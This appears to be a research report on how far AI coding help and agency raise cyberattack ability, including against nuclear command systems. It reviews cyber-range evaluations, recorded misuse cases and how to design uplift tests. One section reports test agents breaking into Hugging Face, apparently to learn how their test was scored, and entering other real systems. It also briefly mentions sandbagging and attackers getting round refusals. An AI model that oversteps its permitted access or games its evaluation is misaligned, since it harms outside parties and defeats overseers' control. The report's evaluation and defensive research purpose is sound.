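In 2026, Sperisen and colleagues gave Claude Code the hacking exercises that people had attempted in RAND's trial. Claude Code is an Anthropic program that runs a Claude model as an agent on the user's computer. Using the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models, it solved each exercise in under an hour, including the harder ones that almost no one with a chatbot had solved. Model fees for the whole set came to less than $20.

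The researchers' prompts to the agent contained no meaningful security knowledge, and they stepped in mainly when a process had stopped responding. They concluded that anyone who can install Claude Code could now carry out attacks of this difficulty. Some people would find the installation daunting, but a chatbot without agency could help them with it.

RAND's result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from agency, because the 2026 models were newer as well as agentic. The studies also used different people. The first used volunteers, and the second used researchers who knew what a working agent should look like.

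An example with invented figures shows what is missing. Suppose 5 per cent of attempts succeed when people use an older model as a chatbot, and all succeed when a newer model runs as an agent.

| | Used as a chatbot | Run as an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | 5% | Unknown |
| Newer model | Unknown | 100% |

If people using the newer model as a chatbot succeeded 90 per cent of the time, better models would explain most of the improvement. If they succeeded 10 per cent of the time, agency would explain most of it, at least for the newer model. Agency might still add almost nothing to the older model, because an error message helps only if the model can correct the error. In that case, neither agency nor the better model would account for a fixed share of the improvement.

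A fair test would randomly assign people to use the same model either as a chatbot or as an agent, on the same exercises and with the same time limit. Comparing both groups with a third that had only the internet would show how much each version helped. For the chatbot group, the researchers would have to switch off the tools that many chatbots now include. They would also need to record how often people overruled the model, because a chatbot whose user never overrules it is acting more like an agent.

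In a narrower comparison for its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) spent two weeks improving an agent's instructions, tools and surrounding software without changing its model. The agent's success rate on a set of security tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points. It also reached a 25 per cent success rate using only about 13 per cent as much text as it had needed with a basic set-up, which makes each attempt cheaper.

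Both versions were agents, so the comparison shows how much a better agent adds over a plainer one. Going from a chatbot to a plain agent could add more than 10 points or fewer. On general programming tasks, AISI found that the advantage of the best surrounding software was largest in late 2024 and had since narrowed. It couldn't tell whether newer models needed less help or the test had become too easy to show a difference.

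A contest organised by Hack The Box, a company that sells security training, suggests that agents don't help everyone equally. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports on 120 teams that used agents and 958 that didn't. The teams had three days to attempt 36 capture-the-flag challenges. The advantage was greatest for mid-level teams on medium-difficulty tasks, at 3.89 times. Agents helped some weaker teams solve more challenges, but lower-performing teams with agents were 12.5 per cent slower than similar teams without them, and often let the agent repeat unproductive steps.

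That seems to conflict with RAND's finding that novices no longer need expertise. Both can be right, because an agent needs supervision only when it gets stuck and somebody has to see why. RAND's exercises may have been easy enough for its agent to solve alone. The contest results, published in March 2026, may also reflect older models. They are weaker evidence because nothing indicates that the organisers assigned agents at random, and there was no group with chatbots.

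An agent used to attack a military system would probably get stuck. An expert could help it continue, so a state with experts might gain more from the agent than a novice would, even though the novice has more to learn.

### Looking for the step that matters

A model may excel at a task that was never the attacker's main difficulty. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) set out a method for choosing tests with this in mind. They argue that defenders can't tell from a high score on a security exercise which part of an attack has become easier, or what to do about it.

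The researchers began by collecting seven typical attack chains, including deceptive emails, malicious software and the use of previously unknown flaws. They compare this collection to the basket of goods that statisticians use to measure inflation. It is meant to represent what attackers do, and researchers can update it as attackers' habits change.

The team then considered how much time, labour and specialist knowledge each stage of each chain normally takes a human attacker, and how hard the stage is to repeat against more targets. A stage that takes a lot of these resources or is hard to repeat is a possible bottleneck. If AI could make that stage much easier, more people might complete the attack.

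The team worked with outside organisations to write 50 challenges that tested skills needed at the bottlenecks. Some required a model to find and exploit a single flaw, others to avoid detection, and others to reach a goal across several connected computers. The challenges were new, so models couldn't have learned the answers in training. The method's last stage combines the results into an estimate of how far a model reduces the cost of an attack.

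Gemini 2.0 Flash, running as an agent, solved 12 of the 50 challenges and none of the 12 hardest. These published scores are now out of date, but the model's mistakes are still informative. It often got small details of a command wrong, which mattered more in long sequences because one error could spoil the rest. It also fell back on standard approaches, or kept trying slight variations of an approach that had failed.

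The model solved 40 per cent of the challenges about avoiding detection and about 6 per cent of those about exploiting flaws. Rodriguez and colleagues think one reason is that the tasks about avoiding detection didn't usually need a long series of perfectly written commands. If so, the scores reflect the length of the tasks as well as their subject. They also limited each attempt to 30 commands, so a model that recovered slowly from mistakes would have run out of commands.

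The method applies to nuclear weapons better than the scores do. An evaluator would first identify the step that takes the attacker the most effort and resources, then ask whether a model reduces them. For stealing a weapon, that step is probably getting past the guards, which none of DeepMind's 50 challenges involves. For disrupting warning or communications systems, it might be reaching an isolated network. Coding tests would become central only if the most demanding step turned out to be writing or understanding software.

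### Attacks on simulated networks

A cyber range is a simulated computer network where researchers can safely test multi-step attacks. AISI started using ranges because capture-the-flag challenges test separate skills, while a real attacker must combine many in sequence across several computers. Its best-known range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

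In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish a complete run, doing so in 3 of its 10 attempts. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the model had finished 6 of 10. The table shows these results and those from two other ranges.

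| Range | Model | Published in 2026 | Attempts finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones (company network, 32 steps) | Claude Mythos Preview | April | 3 of 10 |
| | Newer version of Mythos Preview | May | 6 of 10 |
| | GPT-5.5 | May | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower (industrial control system) | Claude Mythos Preview | April | None |
| | Newer version of Mythos Preview | May | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy (hardened company network) | GPT-5.6 Sol | December | None |
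| | GPT-6 Astra | December | 11 of 11 |
| | GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 12 of 12 |

Ten attempts are too few to measure small improvements. Even if the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, a gap at least as large as 3 versus 6 would appear by chance more than a third of the time. The increase from no complete runs before April to several by May is more convincing evidence of improvement, particularly since models from two companies completed runs.

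The range results show that a model can have most of the separate skills needed for a network attack and still fail to combine them. Opus 4.6, one of the two models that solved RAND's exercises in under an hour, completed an average of 16 of the 32 steps and never reached the end. Mythos Preview averaged 22. It succeeded at 73 per cent of AISI's expert-level capture-the-flag tasks but finished the whole network attack only 30 per cent of the time.

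Open-weight models show the same gap. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* describes AISI tests in which the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5 on separate security tasks but did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a less capable model, on the cyber range The Last Ones. The scores on separate tasks better indicate what an open-weight model might offer an attacker who uses it without tools, while the range result is more relevant to someone running it as an agent.

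These open-weight models were about four or five months behind the best closed ones on the separate tasks, down from six to ten months in 2025. AISI cautions that this doesn't show whether they will match the later gains of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

### A range with industrial controls

Cooling Tower is the most relevant of the three ranges to a power plant or other industrial site. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* describes it as a simulation of an industrial control system, a computer system that operates machinery. Mythos Preview failed to finish the range in April because it got stuck in the ordinary computer network that came before the industrial equipment, so the failure provides little evidence of how skilled the model is with industrial controls.

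The newer version finished both parts in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI describes both this range and The Last Ones as small, undefended networks in which the attacker already has a way in, and the models weren't penalised for setting off security alerts. A real nuclear plant would have separate safety equipment and operators who might notice strange behaviour. So the result shows that agents can in principle compromise industrial controls, but it doesn't show how a guarded plant would fare.

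### The hardened network

The first two ranges were weakly defended, and their builders had deliberately left a route through them. Zero Energy is a harder range that imitates the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research, with stronger security and no planned route. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models solved it in every completed run without human help.

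Specialists had expected the range to remain unsolved for longer. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it, and a model solved it the first time the institute used it, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that a typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

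The agents ran experiments, combined what they learned about different systems, and built or repaired their own software tools. AISI hadn't seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges. It is the clearest example here of coding and agency working together, because an agent could find that a tool it had written didn't work and fix it before going on. Someone with a chatbot could ask for the same tool, but would have to notice the failure and describe it well enough for the model to correct it.

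GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time on Zero Energy, although The Decoder reported that it had the best result to date on The Last Ones, a weaker network. Success against a weak network was therefore a poor guide to how a model would do against a stronger one. Evaluators who concluded from Sol's failure that later models would also fail would have been wrong within one generation.

The December result has several limitations:

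- AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, so an ordinary customer wouldn't get the same help.
- The network had automatic protection on its computers, but no person or AI was responding to the attack.
- The goal was narrow, and the network was small, with no real users and none of the old equipment that accumulates in most organisations.
- A mistake in the set-up gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended.

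Where the test started matters for isolated networks. The models had no login details, but Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes AISI as saying that they began from "a position of assumed compromise", meaning that the attacker had already got partway in. AISI plans to test future models from both outside and inside the network.

AISI describes its result as a minimum, because larger budgets, better surrounding software or a human guide might improve it. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, however, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre says the tests provide no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. He adds that the simulated network may still be more secure than many real ones.

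Both warnings are reasonable, but Haigh's matters more here because it considers what would happen if somebody interfered, while AISI's covers only what the models can do when nobody does. Fifteen hours is quick for an unwatched attack, but it would give a security team many chances to notice, and nuclear forces presumably have such teams.

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) proposes exercises in which AI defenders watch a network, strengthen it and respond while an AI attacks it. Without defenders, the attacker succeeded between 41 and 100 per cent of the time, depending on the scenario. Some of these exercises were what the paper calls "military-grade", which refers to their standard. The researchers didn't test real military systems. As the paper points out, better underlying models help both attackers and defenders, so an attacker's score on an undefended network is a poor measure of who would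 win.

The models worked alone in all of AISI's range tests, and Zorz notes that AISI didn't measure how much they could help a human attacker. A person using the same model in a chat window might reach the same goal slowly, or might give up early.

### Do better programmers make better hackers?

Coding and hacking ability have improved at similar rates. AISI measures hacking ability by how long a human expert would need for the tasks that a model completes 80 per cent of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, this time was 16 minutes. In February 2026, AISI estimated that this time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Using data from METR, it calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months for software engineering over a similar period.

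At those rates, the length of hacking tasks that models can manage grows almost sixfold in a year, and the length of programming tasks about sevenfold. Leaving out any one model shifts AISI's estimate of the doubling time for hacking to between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so the difference between the two rates may not be real. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than the hacking trend predicted. They solved nearly all of AISI's longest tasks, so AISI could not measure exactly how far above the trend they were.

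Earlier results follow the same pattern. AISI found that the best models of late 2023 completed fewer than 5 per cent of programming tasks that would take a person at least an hour, while the best models of mid-2025 completed more than 40 per cent. On security tasks suited to an entry-level professional, the success rate rose from under 9 per cent to about 50 per cent over roughly the same period.

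Models have become better at both coding and hacking, but this doesn't show that better coding causes better hacking. Both may have improved because models reason for longer, use tools more reliably or recover better from mistakes. Developers may also have trained them directly on security tasks.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports sceptics' argument that GPT-5.5, a competing model, matched Mythos Preview on a range of security tests. If two companies reached a similar level within weeks, the skill probably doesn't depend on a secret that only one of them has. It could still come from security training that both companies do, so the similar results suggest shared progress but don't show that coding ability caused it.

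Researchers could get stronger evidence than the trend lines provide by training one copy of a model on ordinary programming and another on something unrelated, then giving both the same security tasks. If only the programming copy improved, that would be clear evidence that learning to code helps with security tasks. Researchers could also compare many models with similar general ability but different coding scores.

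Coding ability surely contributes, since an agent that can't write a working program can't build the tools it needs. But the range results suggest that hacking also takes other abilities, such as staying on course for 15 hours and abandoning a failed idea. These are useful in many kinds of work, so a developer who wanted to limit hacking could hardly remove them without making the model worse at ordinary jobs.

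### Why the skill may not carry over to military systems

Developers train models, and researchers test them, mainly on widely used software. Familiarity seems to help a great deal. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a company article that relays OpenAI's figures, reports that Astra's score on one security test fell from 100 per cent to 39 per cent when OpenAI rebuilt the test without historical flaws. Astra's training data may have included descriptions of the older flaws, but the new tasks could also be harder for other reasons, so familiarity may not explain the whole drop.

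Even so, 39 per cent is a high score on flaws that the model couldn't have memorised. NeuralTrust puts GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the same flaws at 11.5 per cent and takes the improvement as evidence of real reasoning. Models do much better on flaws they may have seen before, but they are also getting better at ones they haven't seen.

No public test settles how this would apply to nuclear command and control, but a model would probably do worse there. The equipment is rare and secret, so a model would have little to learn from in training, and an attacker may not have the code for the model to read or a copy for an agent to practise on. Not having a copy matters most for agents, because they succeed by trial and error.

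Agency adds least on the systems that are hardest to reach, those isolated by an air gap. An agent outside the gap can prepare a program, but it can't see what the program does on the other side or correct it. Someone would have to carry the program in and bring the results out, perhaps only once. For that part of the attack, the agent would be little better than a chatbot, however well it did on a cyber range.

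Models' unfamiliarity with a system may not reliably protect it. Modern replacements for old military equipment may use common kinds of software that are familiar to models. On Zero Energy, agents without internet access still found routes that the builders hadn't planned. A state might also build its own copy of a system for agents to practise on, so better coding agents could widen the gap between states and everyone else on the most secret systems, even while narrowing it on ordinary ones.

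## Recorded misuse and real intrusions

There seems to be no public case of anyone using a language model against nuclear weapons or the systems that command them. But people have used models to break into government networks, write spying software and develop guidance software for missiles. In most of the hacking operations Anthropic described in September 2026, the model ran as an agent, though people still chose the targets and decided what to do with the results.

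### What a case can prove

A documented case proves that something is possible and gives a rough idea of who does it, but it can't show how often attackers fail or go unnoticed. If a developer reports ten successful break-ins, the success rate could be 50% or close to zero, depending on whether the attackers made 20 attempts or 20,000. The developer usually doesn't know how many attempts they made.

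Recorded cases also have no control group. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes lone attackers doing work that would once have needed a team. The comparison with a team is an informed judgement, but nobody watched the same people try without a model.

Most public cases come from the companies that sell the models, and each company sees mainly what happens on its own service. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer leaves no record with any of these companies. Anthropic says it chose its most notable and novel cases rather than typical ones. It also has a commercial interest in showing that its models are powerful and that it catches people who misuse them.

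*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) gives a better idea of ordinary misuse because its sample is larger. It covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 69 per cent had used Claude to develop attack tools, mostly malicious software. Only 6.5 per cent had used it to move from one computer to another inside a victim's network. The sample includes only banned accounts with enough detail to classify, so the percentages may not hold for other attackers.

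### Answers and code

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) reported that attackers mostly use AI as other users do, to research things and fix problems. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) similarly describes attackers fitting AI into their existing ways of working.

A model that only answers questions can still contribute to a real attack. The February 2026 edition of Google's tracker describes a group that used Gemini to look for the email addresses and account details of particular people. Soon afterwards, the group sent deceptive emails to all of those accounts as part of a campaign aimed at Ukraine and the defence sector. A North Korean group used Gemini to study job roles and salaries at defence and cybersecurity companies, which could help it pose as a recruiter. In both cases, the model gathered and organised information, and people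 contacted the targets.

Google had not yet seen state-backed groups gain abilities that fundamentally changed the threat. That was a judgement about late 2025.

A Chinese defence writer with a team of three used Claude for something closer to the Vienna specialists' main worry, combining public information. Anthropic says the writer tried over dozens of sessions to identify a component of a foreign microwave weapon and the company that supplied it, but doesn't say whether the identification was correct. Claude also helped the writer with a 23-page report for Chinese leaders on similar weapons. The case shows that people already use models to piece together facts about weapons, but not that they obtain any secrets this way.

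Another user, a procurement manager in Moscow, had Claude draft requests to suppliers and find intermediaries for goods with both civilian and military uses. Anthropic found this hard to detect because each request looked like normal business. This kind of logistical help might matter to a nuclear smuggler, but suppliers don't list plutonium for sale as they do the goods this manager was buying.

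Models also write code for people who then use it themselves. An Iranian attacker used free Claude accounts to develop software for spying on other Iranians, including a program that recorded what they typed. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but its safeguards worked less consistently on other requests. Anthropic says the attacker used Claude to build and test the software, but not to run live operations. This is probably the clearest recorded example of a model without agency helping with a serious intrusion tool.

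A person doesn't need to be a good programmer to benefit from such help. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) describes a criminal with only basic coding skills who sold ransomware that AI had written.

In May 2026, Google reported the first case in which it believed criminals had used AI to develop a program exploiting a previously unknown flaw. They planned to use it against many victims, but Google worked with the software's maker and may have stopped them. Google inferred AI's involvement from the program itself, which included an invented severity rating. That evidence can't show whether the model had been answering questions or acting as an agent. The flaw was useful only to someone with a valid login, so the attackers would have had to get one first.

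People also use models to write false messages, which could matter for the fourth outcome, disturbing warning or communications. A Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic forged government documents, including communications from the defence ministry. Getting the right people to believe a convincing falsehood is still hard, even though writing one has become easy. Anthropic found that most of the influence campaigns it uncovered attracted little genuine attention, and that those carried by state media reached the most people.

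### Letting the model act

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-known case of attackers using a model as an agent. Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September 2025 and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025), the group targeted about 30 organisations in technology, finance, chemicals and government, and Claude Code did 80 to 90 per cent of the work.

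Claude explored the targets' networks, looked for weaknesses, broke in and sorted the stolen data. The human operators chose the targets, built the system that directed Claude, and stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each attack. Only a few of the attacks succeeded. Claude made mistakes, such as inventing login details or presenting public information as a secret discovery, so someone had to check its claims.

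The remaining 10 or 20 per cent of the work may include the steps that a novice can't do. This group had the skill to build its own control system, and presumably the backing of a state.

By 2026, Anthropic was finding attackers with far fewer resources who worked the same way. Three of its cases show how the work was divided.

| Attacker | What the agents did | What people still did | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
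| A Russian-speaking espionage group | Ran deceptive email campaigns, rebuilt tools that security products had detected, sorted stolen data | Chose targets and adjusted the agents' instructions | More than 20 organisations targeted |
| One French-speaking political activist | Explored websites, reviewed code and checked possible weaknesses | Chose political targets and published stolen data | Access to at least 14 of 42 targets |
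| A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates | Searched for unknown flaws in security products, sometimes while the group was away | Built the system, used its results and took part in break-ins | About 50 organisations targeted |

The activist's results are the most surprising, because one person broke into at least a third of his targets. But the targets were political parties, media organisations and their suppliers, which are far less protected than a nuclear command network. Anthropic adds that none of the operations depended on a wholly new technique. The attackers used familiar weaknesses, such as stolen passwords and outdated software, and the agents let them try more of these in less time. eSecurity Planet's *Google Warns Hackers Are Turning AI Agents Into Attack Tools* gives a similar example from Google, in which attackers used agents to collect large numbers of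 login details in under six hours.

The Chinese-speaking group's agents could test their ideas on laboratory copies of the security products, and in one month they identified more than a dozen possible new flaws. Anyone can buy such products, but an attacker would first need to obtain launch equipment to do the same with it.

More autonomous use of AI doesn't necessarily cause more harm. Anthropic reports that people directed every step in several of its most serious cases. Guru and colleagues scored each banned account on how worrying its use of AI was, and found no significant difference between people who used only the chat window and those who used agentic coding tools. This is a reason not to treat chat as harmless. But the score doesn't predict whether an attack would succeed, and because 80 per cent of the attackers had used Claude Code, the comparison included far fewer chat-only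 users.

### Missile software in Yemen

In the recorded case closest to strategic weapons, Anthropic found a group in northern Yemen working on a guided rocket, a ballistic missile meant to fly more than 2,000 kilometres, and a family of missiles that included a hypersonic design. The group used Claude Code in place of software engineers to develop the programs that steer and stabilise a missile. It ran several copies of Claude at once, with one writing code, another doing research and a third reviewing the code.

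Coding ability was central in this case because guidance is a software problem and the group already had hardware and relevant expertise. A field test of the guided rocket still appears to have failed, and the group returned to Claude within hours to ask why. Anthropic has no evidence that the group ever produced a working weapon.

Anthropic banned the accounts, but the group had already used Claude to write simulation software that works without Claude.

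The case suggests that coding help can matter a great deal to an organisation that lacks only programmers. It provides little evidence about seizing a nuclear weapon, because the group was building its own missiles and Anthropic mentions no nuclear warhead.

### When developers lost control of their own agents

Some intrusions in 2026 had no human attacker. In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack, and OpenAI later found that its agents had probably carried it out. METR investigated and reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, apparently to find out how the test was scored.

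Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three real organisations during misconfigured tests. In September, the Associated Press reported OpenAI's disclosure that its agents had probed US government websites. Probing a website is less serious than breaking into it, and public websites are very different from military command networks.

These incidents involved agents, not models that only answer questions, and the agents weren't helping anyone who wanted a weapon. They show that an agent may attack a target its operator never chose, which would be especially dangerous if the operator worked near military systems. The developers' restrictions were meant to keep the test agents off real networks, but they failed. An air gap should be harder to cross than a software restriction, but people can set that up wrongly too.

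### Nuclear plants before AI

Attackers reached computers at nuclear facilities long before chatbots existed, but usually got no further than office systems. In 2014, hackers published plant designs and staff details taken from South Korea's nuclear operator. In 2019, India's operator confirmed finding malware on an office computer at the Kudankulam plant. Both operators said their reactors' control systems were unaffected.

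Accidental infections can reach further into a nuclear facility's systems. In 2003, a self-spreading program disabled a safety display at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio for nearly five hours. Nobody had aimed the program at the plant, and the reactor was already shut down.

Stuxnet is the main exception. Researchers discovered this malicious program in 2010, after it had damaged centrifuges at Natanz in Iran. Centrifuges spin at high speed to enrich uranium for reactor fuel or, at higher levels of enrichment, for weapons. Most experts believe that the United States and Israel created Stuxnet, though neither government has acknowledged it. Albright, Brannan and Walrond wrote in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (2010) that it might have destroyed about 1,000 machines, roughly a tenth of those installed. Iran replaced them and continued enriching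 uranium.

Falliere, O Murchu and Chien (2011), who analysed Stuxnet for the security company Symantec, estimated in *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* that five to ten core programmers, not counting managers and testers, might have needed six months to write the program. That is two and a half to five years of work for one programmer. A coding agent might now do much of it in far less time.

Besides programming skill, the creators needed detailed knowledge of the plant, and Falliere and colleagues thought they would also have needed a copy of its control equipment for testing. The New York Times reported in 2011 that Israel had tested the program on centrifuges like Iran's. Because the plant's control network was isolated, someone probably had to carry the program inside. A model could have written code, but it couldn't have supplied the centrifuges, the stolen details of the plant or the person to bring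 the program in. Better coding tools would therefore have saved a state some time, but a novice still couldn't have carried out the operation.

Stuxnet was also far from seizing a weapon. Natanz had no finished weapons, and the attackers gained no uranium and no authority over anyone's missiles. Launching a weapon on a false order would require a long series of machines and people to work correctly, while the attackers only needed machines to break. Stuxnet most closely resembles the fourth outcome. It shows that a determined state can disrupt isolated, well-protected equipment, and some military communications may be no better protected than Natanz was.

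### Why silence is weak evidence

None of the misuse cases here involved nuclear weapons or their command systems. Anthropic's September 2026 report covers seven kinds of misuse, including biological and conventional weapons but not nuclear ones. The company may have found no nuclear misuse, or it may have found some and told only the authorities. It has already kept the results of the government's nuclear tests of Claude secret.

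A government that discovered an attack on its command network would have even stronger reasons to keep it secret. Announcing it could reveal a weakness, show the attacker what had been detected, and make an opponent doubt that the country could retaliate. A capable state might also avoid commercial AI services. One Chinese defence researcher in Anthropic's report was using Claude but also running a separate model on an internal network.

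Outsiders can learn more from the lack of reports if attempts are likely to become public. Suppose, for illustration, that three groups had tried to use a model in this way. If each attempt had a nine in ten chance of becoming public, the chance of hearing about none would be one in a thousand. If each had only a one in ten chance, the chance of hearing about none would be 73 per cent, and outsiders could learn almost nothing from the lack of reports.

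The lack of reported cases is stronger evidence about novices than about states, because a novice is more likely to use a well-known chatbot, say plainly what he wants and get caught. A developer could also report such a clumsy attempt without revealing secrets. If hundreds of people were making serious attempts with commercial models, some cases would probably have come out by now, but one careful attempt by a state could easily have stayed hidden.

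## How to design a test for this risk

A well-designed trial can measure how much a model adds, which recorded cases can't show. Separating the effect of coding help from that of agency takes at least four groups, and researchers can measure only the steps they can safely imitate. Nobody seems to have published such a test for a system like those that carry nuclear warnings and orders.

### Working back from the threat

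Beth Barnes, whose team tested GPT-4 before its release, was head of research at METR when she explained to Daniel Filan how she designs tests (*AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes*). She starts with a story of how something very bad might happen, asks what activities it involves, and turns one of them into a task that researchers can run repeatedly. Many benchmarks instead begin with questions that are easy to collect, and models often master those before they can do the real work.

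Each stage makes the test less realistic. Even a harmless version of the activity might take weeks and cost tens of thousands of dollars, so researchers also need shorter tasks that they can repeat often enough to reduce the effect of luck. Barnes wants to know at every stage how well the cheaper task represents the more realistic one. She points out that a medical exam is a fairly good guide to whether a person will be a good doctor, but a much worse guide for a model, whose strengths are different.

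CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* helps with choosing the threat. It compares a harmful outcome to a gate and an attacker's resources to a ladder. An actor reaches the gate when the outcome becomes feasible for that actor. The rungs are things like money, skills, staff, materials and access. AI can add rungs, but how much they matter depends on which ones the actor already had. CSIS wants evaluators to measure:

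- the harmful outcome, and the point at which it becomes feasible
- the actor, and what it already has
- the bottleneck that the model weakens
- the change in speed, scale, reliability, concealment or the expertise required
- the human work and physical obstacles that remain
- whether the same ability also helps defenders

This list should stop evaluators from treating a high score as a danger in itself. The ladders can mislead, though, because they suggest that enough rungs of one kind make up for missing rungs of another. Coding skill can't replace plutonium, for example. The ladders also reflect the author's judgement, not measurements.

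### An invented flood barrier

Suppose evaluators want to know whether a small group with ordinary programming skills could disturb an isolated warning system. They invent a town with a flood barrier. Sensors measure the water, computers with no outside connection display the level, and two operators decide whether to close the gates. The attackers succeed if the screens show a false level for ten minutes and neither operator objects. Their success would resemble the fourth outcome, disturbing warning or communications, which doesn't give anyone control of a weapon.

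The evaluators then list what the attackers must do:

- understand the barrier from its documents
- write a program that changes the display
- get the program onto the isolated computers
- correct it after seeing what happened
- avoid making the operators suspicious

To find the bottlenecks, the evaluators could ask a few specialists to attempt the exercise and record where they get stuck. This would also reveal faults in the task. Barnes recalls an engineer at Anthropic who got no score on a test task after spending the whole time on an ambitious idea that failed. She also warns that a task may work on a researcher's laptop but be impossible on the computers used for the real test.

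Getting the program inside would probably be the hardest step in a real attack, but volunteers can't safely attempt it, so the evaluators do it for them. Each participant may send in a program up to three times and receives a short printed record after each attempt. The test therefore measures success only among attackers who already have someone to carry the program in. If only one group in a thousand could find such a person, the chance of the whole attack succeeding would be a thousandth of the measured success rate.

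The evaluators write the barrier's software themselves, so no model has seen it in training and participants don't learn how to attack a real system. People play the operators, because falsifying a screen would be too easy if nobody were watching it.

### Four groups

The evaluators randomly assign participants to four groups. Everyone gets the same documents, the same amount of time and a web browser without AI features. Three groups also get the same model, with the same settings. This avoids the problem with RAND's two studies, in which both the models and the way people used them changed.

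The table shows invented results for the isolated barrier, and for a second version that participants can reach over a network.

| Group | What the model does | What the person does | Success, isolated | Success, connected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only | Nothing | Everything | 5% | 10% |
| Model that answers | Explains and writes code | Runs the code and chooses every step | 15% | 25% |
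| Model with code execution | Also runs its code when asked, and reports the result | Chooses every step | 25% | 40% |
| Agent | Runs code and chooses the next step itself | Sets the goal and can interrupt | 30% | 80% |

Comparing the internet-only group with the group that has a model that answers measures everything a chatbot adds, including explanations, plans and code. On the isolated barrier, the difference is 10 percentage points.

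Comparing the model that only answers with the model that can also execute code isolates the benefit of letting a model run the code it writes, which is another 10 points. Both models can write programs, so this comparison captures only part of what people mean by coding help. To measure the benefit of writing code, the evaluators would need a fifth group whose model could explain things but not produce code.

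The last two groups differ in agency, since both models can run code but only the agent chooses its next step. In these invented results, agency adds 5 points on the isolated barrier and 40 on the connected one. The agent can't see what happens on the isolated computers between deliveries, so it gains little from acting quickly. A real test might find a different pattern, but it would need to include both versions of the barrier to show it.

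The evaluators must also decide whether to give participants a copy of the barrier's software to practise on. If only the agent had one, the last comparison would measure the benefit of the copy as well as the benefit of agency.

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends at least three conditions for any test of harmful uplift: people alone, AI alone, and people with AI. The flood-barrier test has no AI-alone condition, but the evaluators could easily add one by giving the agent the goal and leaving it to work. If the agent also succeeded 30 per cent of the time by itself, the people in the agent group would be contributing nothing. Attackers' skill would then matter much less, at least for this part of the attack.

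These comparisons don't show how many people would attempt such an attack or find someone to carry their program, what a state could do with a year and its own engineers, or how real operators would behave in a crisis. They also don't test whether someone could get past the guards around a nuclear weapon, because the exercise doesn't include any.

### Bringing out the model's full ability

An evaluator who asks a model a question once, in the simplest way, may badly underestimate what the model can do. Bringing out its full ability is called elicitation, and can involve better prompts, more attempts, tools or further training.

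OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes testing a version of the model that almost never refuses, using the most capable settings and the best available surrounding software. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound on the model's ability, because users may later find better methods.

Developers have sometimes fallen short of this. Anthropic (2026) reports in the public history of its safety policy that some of its tests before October 2024 lacked basic techniques, such as making several attempts and keeping the best, or having the model reason in writing before it answers. The company thought there was a low risk that it had greatly underestimated its models.

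A model that succeeds one time in ten has a 65 per cent chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts. But an attacker benefits from the extra attempts only if he can try them all and tell which one worked. On the isolated barrier he gets three tries, so his chance is 27 per cent. An evaluator who reported the best of ten would overstate what the attacker could do.

Barnes said there was no good systematic way to be sure that nobody would find a trick the evaluators had missed. She would be more reassured if a model still couldn't make the important decisions in a task, such as when to abandon a failing plan, even after being trained specifically on them. But in most cases, she said, models do about as well as people once they have a reasonably large set of examples. With GPT-4, her team had expected users to discover abilities the evaluators had missed, but users found fewer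 than she had feared.

A model might also perform worse on purpose during a test, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's framework suggests either finding a way to overcome this or making a cautiously high estimate of the model's ability.

Refusals hide ability too, so evaluators should run the barrier test with both the ordinary model and a version that doesn't refuse. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in a test of attempts to get around its cyber safeguards, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The improvement is large, but the refusal rate doesn't show whether answers to the remaining 8.5 per cent of requests would have helped an attacker finish anything.

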